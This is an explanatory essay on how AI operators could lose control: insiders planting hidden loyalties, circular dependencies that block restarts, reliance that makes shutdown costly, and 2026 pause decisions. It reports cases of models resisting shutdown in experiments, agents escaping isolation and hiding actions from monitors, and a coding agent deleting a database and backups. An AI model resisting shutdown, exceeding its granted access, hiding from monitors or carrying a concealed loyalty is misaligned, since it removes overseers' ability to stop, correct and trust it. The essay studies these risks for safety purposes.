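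Suppose an engineer trains a model to behave normally unless an instruction would harm him, and then to give a plausible reason for not carrying it out. His colleagues test the model, stop it and restart it, and everything works. They then use it to monitor other systems for intruders and to help write code for the next model. When they later try to act against the engineer, the model doesn't report what he is doing. Restoring an earlier version may not help, because they may not have kept one from before he introduced the loyalty. The next model may also be loyal to him if this one helped train it.

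Doubts about whether trained models have goals that would lead them to take control matter less here, because an insider is deliberately trying to create such a goal. But the insider can't be sure that the model will always serve him, just as developers can't be sure that theirs will always accept shutdown. He can hardly test it in the situation that matters most without giving himself away. He also has to alter the training without his colleagues noticing. The court cases don't show how hard this is, because none of them involved a model.

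Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects guard against the wider danger by making and enforcing rules against misuse, auditing their systems for secret loyalties and sharing their most capable systems with several other parties. They want governments to strengthen oversight of these projects and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Using several providers seems especially sensible, because a loyalty hidden in one company's model would then not extend to everything a government runs. Sharing capable systems more widely makes it harder for one group to have exclusive access, but it also increases the number of people who could misuse their access.

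### Divided duties and access logs

The usual reply is that organisations have long experience of handling untrustworthy employees. They divide duties so that no one can do serious damage alone, and they log access so that anyone who tries will probably face the consequences. On this view, good security practice is enough to protect an AI company from a coup by insiders.

San Francisco had something like divided duties when several engineers shared the passwords, but it lost that arrangement gradually, and a manager let it happen. Childs's supervisor, Herbert Tong, knew by May 2007 that only Childs could administer the network, and understood the danger. He was under pressure to finish the project and feared that Childs would work less hard if he raised the matter. He also thought the city could use the devices' password recovery feature if necessary, but Childs had disabled the feature or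 made it useless. AI companies also work to deadlines with engineers who are hard to replace, so a manager there could easily let the same thing happen.

Having many administrator accounts did not protect Rhyne's employer, because one account could delete the others. Extra administrators help a company if one of them falls ill or refuses to cooperate, but if one attacks the rest, the company needs a rule that nobody can remove the others alone. Even that rule would help little if one person could obtain several people's keys. According to the complaint, Rhyne had opened a company spreadsheet that contained the password for the administrator account he later used.

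In Lu's case, the normal response to a suspect employee set off the damage. The company had already reduced his access in 2018, as good practice would suggest, but he still had enough to plant code that activated when the company disabled his account. A review of the code before it ran might have caught it.

Logs helped investigators identify Rhyne but did not stop him. Investigators traced the commands to a hidden virtual machine, a simulated computer on the company's network, and from there to his account and laptop. They compared his logins with the building's entry records and camera footage. He had created the machine more than two weeks before the lockout, and he set up the commands that morning, nearly eight hours before the first one ran. But the administrators found out only when they began to lose their accounts.

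An insider can also mislead the people who read the logs. Maxwell Schultz, a contractor, attacked his former employer's network after losing his job and caused more than $860,000 in losses. He used another employee's account to mask his activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former contractor sent to federal prison for hacking employer's network in retaliation*. Nickolas Sharp stole data from a New York technology company in December 2020 and tried to extort a ransom for it while supposedly helping to deal with the theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*. His case shows that the person investigating an incident may be the one who caused it, although it was not a lockout.

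Most of these failures have ordinary remedies, so the reply is a good one when the insider is an employee. The cases mainly show companies and a city failing to take available precautions, and the prospect of prison presumably deters many others. The reply is much weaker when the insider is a leader, who can appoint the people who read the logs and dismiss anyone who insists on divided duties. It also only partly addresses secret loyalties. A log might show who changed a model's training data on a particular day, but someone would still have to work out what the change had done to the model.

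## The argument that system design and dependence would remove control

Operators could also lose control of an AI system without anyone trying to take it from them. Engineers might make separate, sensible decisions about where to run the login service and where to store the keys, and years later the company might find that it can't start its own servers after a power cut. Or so many customers might rely on the model that nobody dares to switch it off. People who worry about this can point to telephone networks and data centres whose owners lost control of them by accident, so they don't need to assume a scheming AI or a disloyal employee.

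Poor design mostly threatens an operator's ability to restart or restore a system, while dependence mostly threatens the ability to stop it. The two problems are connected, because an operator that isn't sure it can restart a system has a good reason not to stop it.

### Circular dependence

Suppose an operator runs its AI models and its login service on the same cluster of servers. The servers' disks are encrypted, so each server has to fetch a key from a key store when it starts. The key store releases keys only after a successful login. If all the servers shut down at once, none of them can restart, because getting a key requires the login service, which runs on those servers.

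Nobody notices this while the system is running. Engineers restart the servers a few at a time to install updates, so a copy of the login service is always working somewhere and each server gets its key. They could do this every week for ten years without trouble. If a fire or an emergency shutdown then stops everything at once, they have to attempt a cold restart, in which no part is already running to help the others start.

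Login can start only after the cluster, the cluster only after the key store, and the key store only after login. Login would therefore have to start before itself, so no starting order works. In general, a valid order exists exactly when the dependencies contain no loops.

The operator may have working servers, intact weights and staff who know all the passwords, and still be unable to start anything. The operator needs a separate recovery path, meaning a way to reach and repair a system without relying on that system. In this example, a recovery path for any one of the three parts would be enough.

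| Part with a separate recovery path | What the operator prepares | Starting order | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | A small standby login server outside the cluster | Login, key store, cluster | Someone has to maintain and protect a second login system |
| Cluster | An offline copy of the start-up keys | Cluster, login, key store | A thief could use the copy |
| Key store | An emergency account that doesn't go through login | Key store, cluster, login | Whoever uses the account avoids the normal checks |

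Operators may not have an emergency account that avoids the normal checks. A disgruntled administrator could misuse such an account, so security staff have good reasons to remove it or make it very hard to use.

A recovery path can also depend on the system without anyone noticing. If the emergency password for a cluster is stored on the company's internal website, and the website runs on that cluster, staff can't get the password when the cluster is down.

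### Facebook, Rogers and Daejeon

On 4 October 2021 an engineer at Facebook issued a routine maintenance command to check the capacity of the backbone, the private network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook (2021) explains that the disconnection then caused a second failure, this time in its DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers stop announcing their location to the internet if they lose contact with the data centres, because that usually indicates a bad connection. All of them lost contact at once, so none could be reached from the internet, although they were still working.

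Many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate also needed DNS, so they failed too. Facebook's out-of-band network, which should have given them another way in, was also down. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where Facebook had deliberately made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*.

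Once the engineers had reconnected the backbone, they had to restore services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have endangered the electrical systems. Facebook had practised restarting after large failures, but never after losing the whole backbone. It concluded that strict security was worth a slower recovery. That is probably right for a social network, but for an AI operator it would depend on what the models were doing while the engineers were trying to get into the building.

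Nine months later the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its network in much the same way. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the outage to staff who deleted a filter while tidying up router settings. Within minutes, a flood of routing information crashed the network's core routers. More than 12 million customers lost service, including emergency calls, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

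Rogers had a management network for repairing its equipment, but it ran over the core that had just failed, so staff had to travel to the routers. They also relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other, so the company had to send SIM cards from competing operators to its remote sites. Staff couldn't get at the failed routers' error logs at first, and it took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers still had earlier states to go back to, but staff had made several changes that night and didn't know which to reverse.

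A much longer outage began on 26 September 2025 at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon, run by the National Information Resources Service (NIRS). Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor computer room to the basement when one sparked and started a fire. All 709 government systems at the centre stopped, and full recovery took 95 days, according to the national AI strategy committee's plan *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that auditors later found the contractors had not fully cut the power or properly insulated the cables.

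The fire in Daejeon involved some circular dependence, though most of the delay came from burnt equipment and poor preparation. Officials first thought that 647 systems had stopped. They established the true number, 709, on 9 October, nearly two weeks after the fire, and only after restoring N-TOPS, the internal system for managing the others, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

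According to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, only 28 of the 647 systems had a backup server. None of the 96 systems in the room that burned had one. The centre had also set no target times for recovery. Staff began with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important systems, and 12 of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

The government eventually restarted all 709 systems but could not restore all their data. It lost 858 terabytes of officials' work files on a storage service called G-Drive because nobody had backed them up, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. Unless copies turn up elsewhere, this loss is irreversible, unlike the 95-day outage, which was slow and expensive to undo.

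None of these was an AI system, but AI operators rely on the same kinds of infrastructure. Facebook and Rogers stopped everything by accident, whereas an AI operator may have to do so deliberately, because a partial stop could leave a copy of a dangerous agent running. If the operator's managers suspect they couldn't restart the cluster from cold, they may delay the shutdown order until they are more certain of the danger.

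### An agent that deleted the backups

An AI agent trying to do ordinary work can also remove an operator's ability to restore a system. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single command did all the damage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours.

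The agent's mistake began in a test environment, but its access credentials also worked on the live system. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Railway's software let one command delete the whole volume without confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Crane blamed this arrangement more than the model. He seems right about the backups, because an engineer with the same credentials could have deleted them by mistake just as quickly.

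Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. The loss had looked irreversible to PocketOS, but someone outside the company could still undo it. A single incident is weak evidence of how often agents do this, but it shows that a company can have backups and still have no independent way to restore its system.

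### Accidents without a broken part

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering that covers more causes of accidents than broken parts. STAMP is a model of accidents that treats safety as a problem of control, and STPA is a procedure for finding hazards with that model. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who controls what, ask how each command could be unsafe, and then work out how that could happen.

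In this model, a controller, such as the staff of an AI company, gives commands to a system and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a "process model", its picture of what state the system is in. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which are easy to see with an order to halt an AI model:

| How the command is unsafe | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | Staff see only the agent's own reports, which look normal |
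| It comes when not needed | A false alarm halts a model that a hospital is using |
| It comes at the wrong time | Managers approve the halt after the agent has made the payments |
| It lasts for the wrong time | Staff lift the halt before they have found the fault |

In all four examples, every piece of equipment could be working. The outages also involved problems other than broken equipment. Facebook's DNS servers were working as designed when they disappeared from the internet. At Rogers, an algorithm had rated a seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but it changed the rating to low for the sixth phase because the earlier ones had gone well. Staff therefore didn't have to test the change that caused the outage in a laboratory or seek higher approval. The company was already underestimating the risk before any router crashed. In Daejeon, officials' count of the damage was off by 62 systems.

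Barrett and colleagues add causes that are more specific to AI. A model may process information much faster than the people controlling it and know more than they do. It may also be so valuable that they come to depend on it. Rules for controlling a system can become inadequate as the system changes, even if everyone follows them. For example, taking half an hour to investigate an alert might be fast enough for an agent that sends ten emails an hour but far too slow for one that sends ten thousand.

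System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is useful for finding hazards, but it doesn't tell an operator how likely they are. Barrett and colleagues examined only a simple arrangement in which people operate a system that contains an AI model. They left out malicious insiders, interacting groups of agents, AI systems that modify themselves and systems with no single controller. The last omission is especially important for dependence, because the people who would suffer from a shutdown often don't work for the operator. They also didn't compare STPA with other methods, and they leave open whether it would work for AI systems more capable than people.

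### Systems that are too costly to stop

Suppose staff at the freight company whose agent books lorries see signs of a fault that has a 5% chance of costing £2 million, and that stopping the agent for a week would remove this risk. The expected loss from leaving it on is 0.05 × £2 million = £100,000. In the agent's first year, the company still employs dispatchers who can book lorries by phone for the week at a cost of £20,000 in overtime, so it stops the agent.

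Three years later the dispatchers have left and most hauliers accept only automated bookings. A week without the agent now costs £600,000, so the company leaves it running, although the evidence of a fault is just as strong as before and the off switch works just as well. On these figures, stopping the agent used to be worthwhile if the chance of the loss was at least 1%, but now the chance would have to be at least 30%. If other people would bear part of the loss, the company might wait longer than it should.

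Dependence is one of at least six properties that can make an AI system hard to switch off. Several of them can arise even if the system does not try to resist shutdown.

| Property | Why it makes stopping harder | How it could arise without hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system's influence grows faster than people can respond | Millions of customers adopt a new model within days |
| Imperceptibility | People don't see the influence or the harm until late | Small errors are scattered among many users |
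| Redundancy | Stopping one part leaves others running | Engineers add spare servers to survive power cuts |
| Dependence | Stopping the system damages other things people value | Businesses build their work around it |
| Defence | Laws, public support or force protect it | A contract promises uninterrupted service |
| Expansion | There are more copies to find | Customers install it on their own machines |

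An operator that prepares only for accidental outages could make its systems harder to stop deliberately. The systems that burned in Daejeon needed standby servers that would take over immediately, and an AI company might want the same for its models. But a standby that starts whenever the main server stops responding will start after a deliberate shutdown as well as after a fire, unless someone disables it first.

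Businesses already have some reason to worry about losing a model they use. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed, because larger ones can afford to use several models. The article also reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. They might still be able to stop one, but they wouldn't know until they tried in an emergency.

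AI companies could face a harder problem if they come to depend on their own models to maintain their code. Suppose a company's engineers use its model to read alerts, trace faults and write repairs, then halt it because they suspect it has been tampering with the code. They would have to inspect a large amount of code without their usual tool, and they couldn't safely turn it back on until they had finished. The more of the code the model wrote, the longer this would take.

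OpenAI's Control Room could create a smaller loop of the same kind. It fails closed, so if its central service broke, the research models would stop. Engineers who relied on those models to repair the service would be unable to fix it unless they could use OpenAI's customer models instead. A company that ran all its models through one switch would not have this option.

### Gradual disempowerment

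If this happened across a whole society, people could lose control of far more than one system. Barrett and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025), among others, for the worry that humanity could lose power very slowly as society came to depend on AI. This is usually called gradual disempowerment, and it is a version of what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control.

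Suppose a tax office hands its audits over to an AI system, a bank hands over its lending decisions, and a ministry hands over the drafting of its regulations. Each institution saves money, and at first each could reverse its decision. Then the bank's system starts using the tax office's results, the ministry's system starts using the bank's forecasts, and the tax office's system applies rules that the ministry's system writes in a form only software can use. The people who used to do the work retire. Eventually no institution can return to the old way of working unless the others do so first. This is like the problem with login, the cluster and the key store, except that nobody has a map of the dependencies or authority over all the parts.

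People would also have less power to object. Davidson and colleagues' argument about coups depends on a plotter needing fewer people who might refuse. If ordinary commercial reasons lead institutions to stop needing people, those people lose the same power to refuse, even without a plot.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this argument has to show that people transfer important decisions to AI systems, that the transfer reduces people's real influence, and that the realistic ways of regaining that influence then disappear. They stress that delegation alone is weak evidence of lost control, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

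The hardest step of the argument to believe is that people would lose every way of going back to working without AI. When South Korea's government lost 709 systems at once, its officials kept working through private messaging apps while engineers rebuilt the systems. Some officials may have lost years of files, but they still knew how to do their jobs. The example is less reassuring for a society in which AI systems had done those jobs for a generation, because people there might no longer know how to do them.

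### Whether operators learn from outages

Engineers can object that operators get their systems back and then fix these weaknesses. After its outage, Rogers built a separate management network and gave its emergency staff phones that work on other companies' networks. In a July 2026 letter on the CRTC's *General Information* page, Rogers says it has carried out all of Xona's recommendations. South Korea's parliament approved 343.4 billion won to improve disaster recovery and gradually move the Daejeon centre, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Railway changed its deletion policy within days.

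Systems may each need another to be running before they can start, but this is an ordinary engineering problem that an operator can find by rehearsing a cold restart before needing one. This is a strong objection to the idea that bad design will permanently remove control.

But companies learn less from each other's outages than from their own. Nine months before Rogers lost its emergency access, Facebook had published an account of losing its own for a similar reason. Precautions can also cause accidents. The workers in Daejeon were moving the batteries because a fire at another South Korean data centre in 2022 had shown the danger of keeping them in computer rooms. Five months before the Daejeon fire, the fire service had wanted to inspect the centre, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms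 blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

The objection is also much weaker against dependence. An outage prompts repairs because everyone notices it, but a company that depends more on its AI system each year may have no outage at all. If the system works well, managers will find it hard to justify paying people to practise working without it, so the company may become less prepared to switch it off.

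Barlet advises companies to keep alternative models available. This would help if one developer had to withdraw a model, but less so if the alternatives had the same fault. The freight company could switch its bookings to another developer's model in an afternoon, but it would still have no dispatchers.

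## The argument that operators will keep control

Sceptics can accept that AI systems may misbehave, that employees may sabotage them and that badly designed systems may fail, but still doubt that operators would lose control for good. They make three independent claims: that people can switch off the data centres that frontier models (the most capable at any time) need, that security and reliability engineering improves with each failure, and that talk of permanent loss draws attention away from nearer harms.

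The best-known sceptics are the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone treating them as "a separate species". They mean this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Narayanan's short answer on catastrophic risks, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, is "We have work to do but we're on track."

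Much of the argument that operators will keep control depends on distinguishing what a system can do from how much power it has. A model that could plan a brilliant fraud can't move money without access to an account. If greater capability automatically brought power, the only real safeguard would be alignment, meaning that the system's goals match what people intend. But if people decide how much power a system gets, operators can intervene in many other ways. *AI as Normal Technology* lists auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", meaning that a program gets only the access its task requires.

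AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that control without alignment is not enough. The two sides disagree largely about whether a system can obtain power that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents did so on a small scale in July, when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Data centres that people can switch off

The same incident also supports the sceptics. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the agents reached the internet but did not copy themselves elsewhere. Their weights kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have stopped the agents once it knew what they were doing.

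The size of a frontier model makes it harder to steal. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the operator limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second. Copying them out would take 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At that rate, only about 11% of the file could have left in the two and a half hours that OpenAI took to stop its agent in September. Even a complete copy would need specialised chips to run on, and the owner of those chips could cut the power.

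These figures are invented, and an insider carrying a disk would not need the network. The claim also applies only to the largest models. A smaller model may be less capable but still able to do harm, and it could run in many more places.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice makes this first claim harder to rely on. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful models to a few organisations, because it creates single points of failure and concentrates power. That worry is reasonable, especially about insiders. But if more organisations hold a model's weights, someone trying to stop the model would have to switch off more data centres.

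A company that can switch off an AI system may choose not to. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who thinks one building could be easy to switch off, also told USA Today that halting a data centre exposes its owner to legal claims and angry customers. He argues that if the owner isn't liable for the damage a rogue agent does, leaving the data centre on may be the rational choice.

### Engineering that improves after failures

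Many security practitioners dislike the idea of a single shutdown button. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security calls a universal kill switch "near impossible". He advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out. He thinks existing defences still work, although attacks will come faster.

Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire. If the freight company's booking agent needed new credentials every midnight, a faulty agent would lose its access that night even if nobody had noticed the fault. The agent would stop unless staff acted to keep it running. However, as with Control Room, an outage of the central service would also stop a healthy agent.

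OpenAI's record in 2026 is a fair test of the claim about learning from failure. After July, the company isolated risky research jobs more strictly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time the model produces a piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, which shows that the company is taking the problem seriously.

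In September another model got online through a configuration error. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

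Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

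The repairs are real, but they don't always arrive before the next failure. During its tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they had not released a new version, so the correction did not yet protect users.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) calls the July break-in a "normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow used this term for a failure that a complex, tightly connected system will eventually produce, however careful its operators are. That classification makes the break-in less mysterious, but it also implies that there will be more.

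Operators can learn from failures if each one leaves them able to try again, as Facebook, Rogers and OpenAI were. People who expect an AI system to hide until it can't be stopped think the important failure will come first and leave no second attempt. The sceptics' best answer is that clumsy attempts will probably come before competent ones, which fits the events of 2026 quite well.

OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. This could help defenders keep up with faster attacks, but it would make the engineering depend on the kind of system it is supposed to control.

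### Nearer harms

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying more attention to how AI can worsen existing social problems than to how it might create new ones, according to a summary of the MIT Technology Review article *Here's why we need to start thinking of AI as "normal"*. A legal review on Jotwell draws a similar lesson from their essay: "We can control it through normal order". On this view, a government that writes laws for an imagined catastrophe may neglect a biased hiring system already rejecting applicants.

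Attention and money are limited, so concern about permanent loss of control could well take effort away from work on other harms. Showing that this has happened would require evidence, and the argument so far rests mostly on plausibility. In 2026, addressing the two concerns often required the same work. For example, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and keeping agents off the internet would protect those organisations whether or not permanent loss is likely.

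The claim is more persuasive where a precaution has drawbacks. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a kill switch could take away AI's help in defending against cyberattacks, including finding and repairing insecure code.

### Whether present systems could take control

The most authoritative support for the sceptics came in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). They also found too little evidence to say when or how systems might become capable of it. Their conclusion covers only systems at the time, so it doesn't support a prediction that operators will keep control.

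Later results give evidence of only some of the necessary abilities. In July and in OpenAI's own tests, agents escaped isolation, moved between systems and exchanged unauthorised messages. The weakness that METR and Redwood found suggests that some concealment was also possible. None of these results shows an agent running its own weights on someone else's servers or holding off an operator who was trying to stop it. The July agents were also working under reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes. The February judgement therefore probably still holds, but by a smaller margin.

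The argument could also go out of date quickly. In November METR found that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is not a sceptic, concedes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he disagrees about later ones.

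### The pauses of 2026

Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, each chose to halt or postpone work on their own models in 2026. OpenAI had paused internal use of one unusually persistent model before July. It then resumed limited use, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Kahn (2026) mentions in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic also paused some of its training.

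The larger pauses affected two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well.

| Company and time | What it stopped or postponed | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Engineers restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then cleared jobs one by one | OpenAI |
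| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | The Tribune |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | UNN |

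The start of OpenAI's September pause is less clear than its end. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on those sites. But an 11-day pause ending on 1 October would have begun on 20 September. On 1 October, the company said it expected to "hit pause" again.

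Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for its weights (*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic may extend the delay in January.

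Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage anyway. But Anthropic had also told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement to investors could have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably postponed something.

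### What a voluntary pause can show

Postponing a training run doesn't require working control over an AI system, because the system doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence that operators will keep control, because OpenAI halted work already under way. But the pauses mainly show that managers can stop a system if they want to and it isn't preventing them, which is consistent with all three rival views.

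Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that operators will keep control and that an AI system will eventually take it. If operators will keep control, a pause this year has a 99% chance of working. If a system will eventually take control, a pause this year still has a 95% chance, because present systems are too weak to resist or have reason to wait. Five successful pauses then multiply the odds that operators will keep control by (0.99 ÷ 0.95)⁵, or about 1.23, which raises that person's confidence only from 50% to 55%.

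The pauses provide even less evidence about a lockout, because nobody was trying to exclude the managers who ordered them. They are more useful against the worry about design, because OpenAI restarted its research jobs after stopping them. However, it restarted some of them one at a time, which is easier than a cold restart of everything at once.

The pauses are also some evidence against the worry about dependence. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and both companies accepted such a delay. But they paused training, internal use and new releases, not products that customers already relied on. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

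Managers may also stop being willing to keep control. Lotz describes an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep it. Amodei objected to the report and rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". In his view, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement.

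Withdrawing a widely used model from its customers for a day would be a harder test than any of these pauses. So would ordering a model to stop halfway through a task when it had a way to continue.

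## Do AI systems interfere with being shut down?

Researchers have ordered many models to stop halfway through simulated tasks. Some kept working, and others interfered with the program that would have stopped them. How often this happens depends on the model, the wording of the order and whether the model has unfinished work. In the largest recent test, the most compliant models kept working after an order to stop in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, while the least compliant did so in more than 1 in 10 cases on one set of tasks.

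### The interrupted maths test

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish asked 13 models to solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that requesting the next problem would start a program that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

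*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to allow it even if that interrupted the task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the researchers wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

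A newer model behaved similarly. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety organisation, gave much the same test to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model disabled the shutdown program in 39% of runs when it had only a warning, and in 2.56% when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*.

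The high figures are less alarming than they look, because in those runs the model hadn't been told to allow shutdown. It had been told to finish the maths problems and warned that something would prevent this. Disabling the shutdown program was still a drastic response, but it didn't break an instruction, as it did in the runs where Grok 4 reached 72%.

### Survival or an unfinished task

At least four explanations have some support, and each predicts that something different should change the rate.

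| Why a model might resist | What should change the rate |
|---|---|
| It values its own survival | Threatening deletion instead of an interruption |
| It is bent on finishing the task | Letting it finish first |
| It can't tell which instruction comes first | Stating which one takes priority |
| It takes the shutdown for part of a puzzle or test | Making the situation more realistic |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two Google DeepMind researchers, tried the first three of these changes in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They ran each version of a similar maths test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, because they counted the model as complying only if its next action was to request the next problem, which would shut it down. Saving its answers first counted as a failure.

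| What Gemini knew | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| A warning arrived without notice | 7% |
| It had advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown took priority over all other instructions, and it should comply by requesting the next problem | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown would wipe it and make way for a newer model | 100% |
| The order to shut down came after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

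If Gemini had been protecting its own existence, the threat to wipe it should have produced at least some resistance. A wish to survive also makes the last row hard to explain. There, the researchers returned to their original instructions and changed only the timing, so that Gemini had no work left to lose, and it shut down every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

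Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions caused most of the resistance. This explanation fits Gemini well but Grok 4 poorly. Grok 4 kept working in two-thirds of runs even though Palisade had told it what to do if the shutdown interrupted its task. For Grok 4, at least, a strong push to finish the task seems the better explanation.

Gemini's written reasoning also gives some support to the idea that it treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. The reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the failures without advance notice, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures with advance notice. One of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end early might be part of the game.

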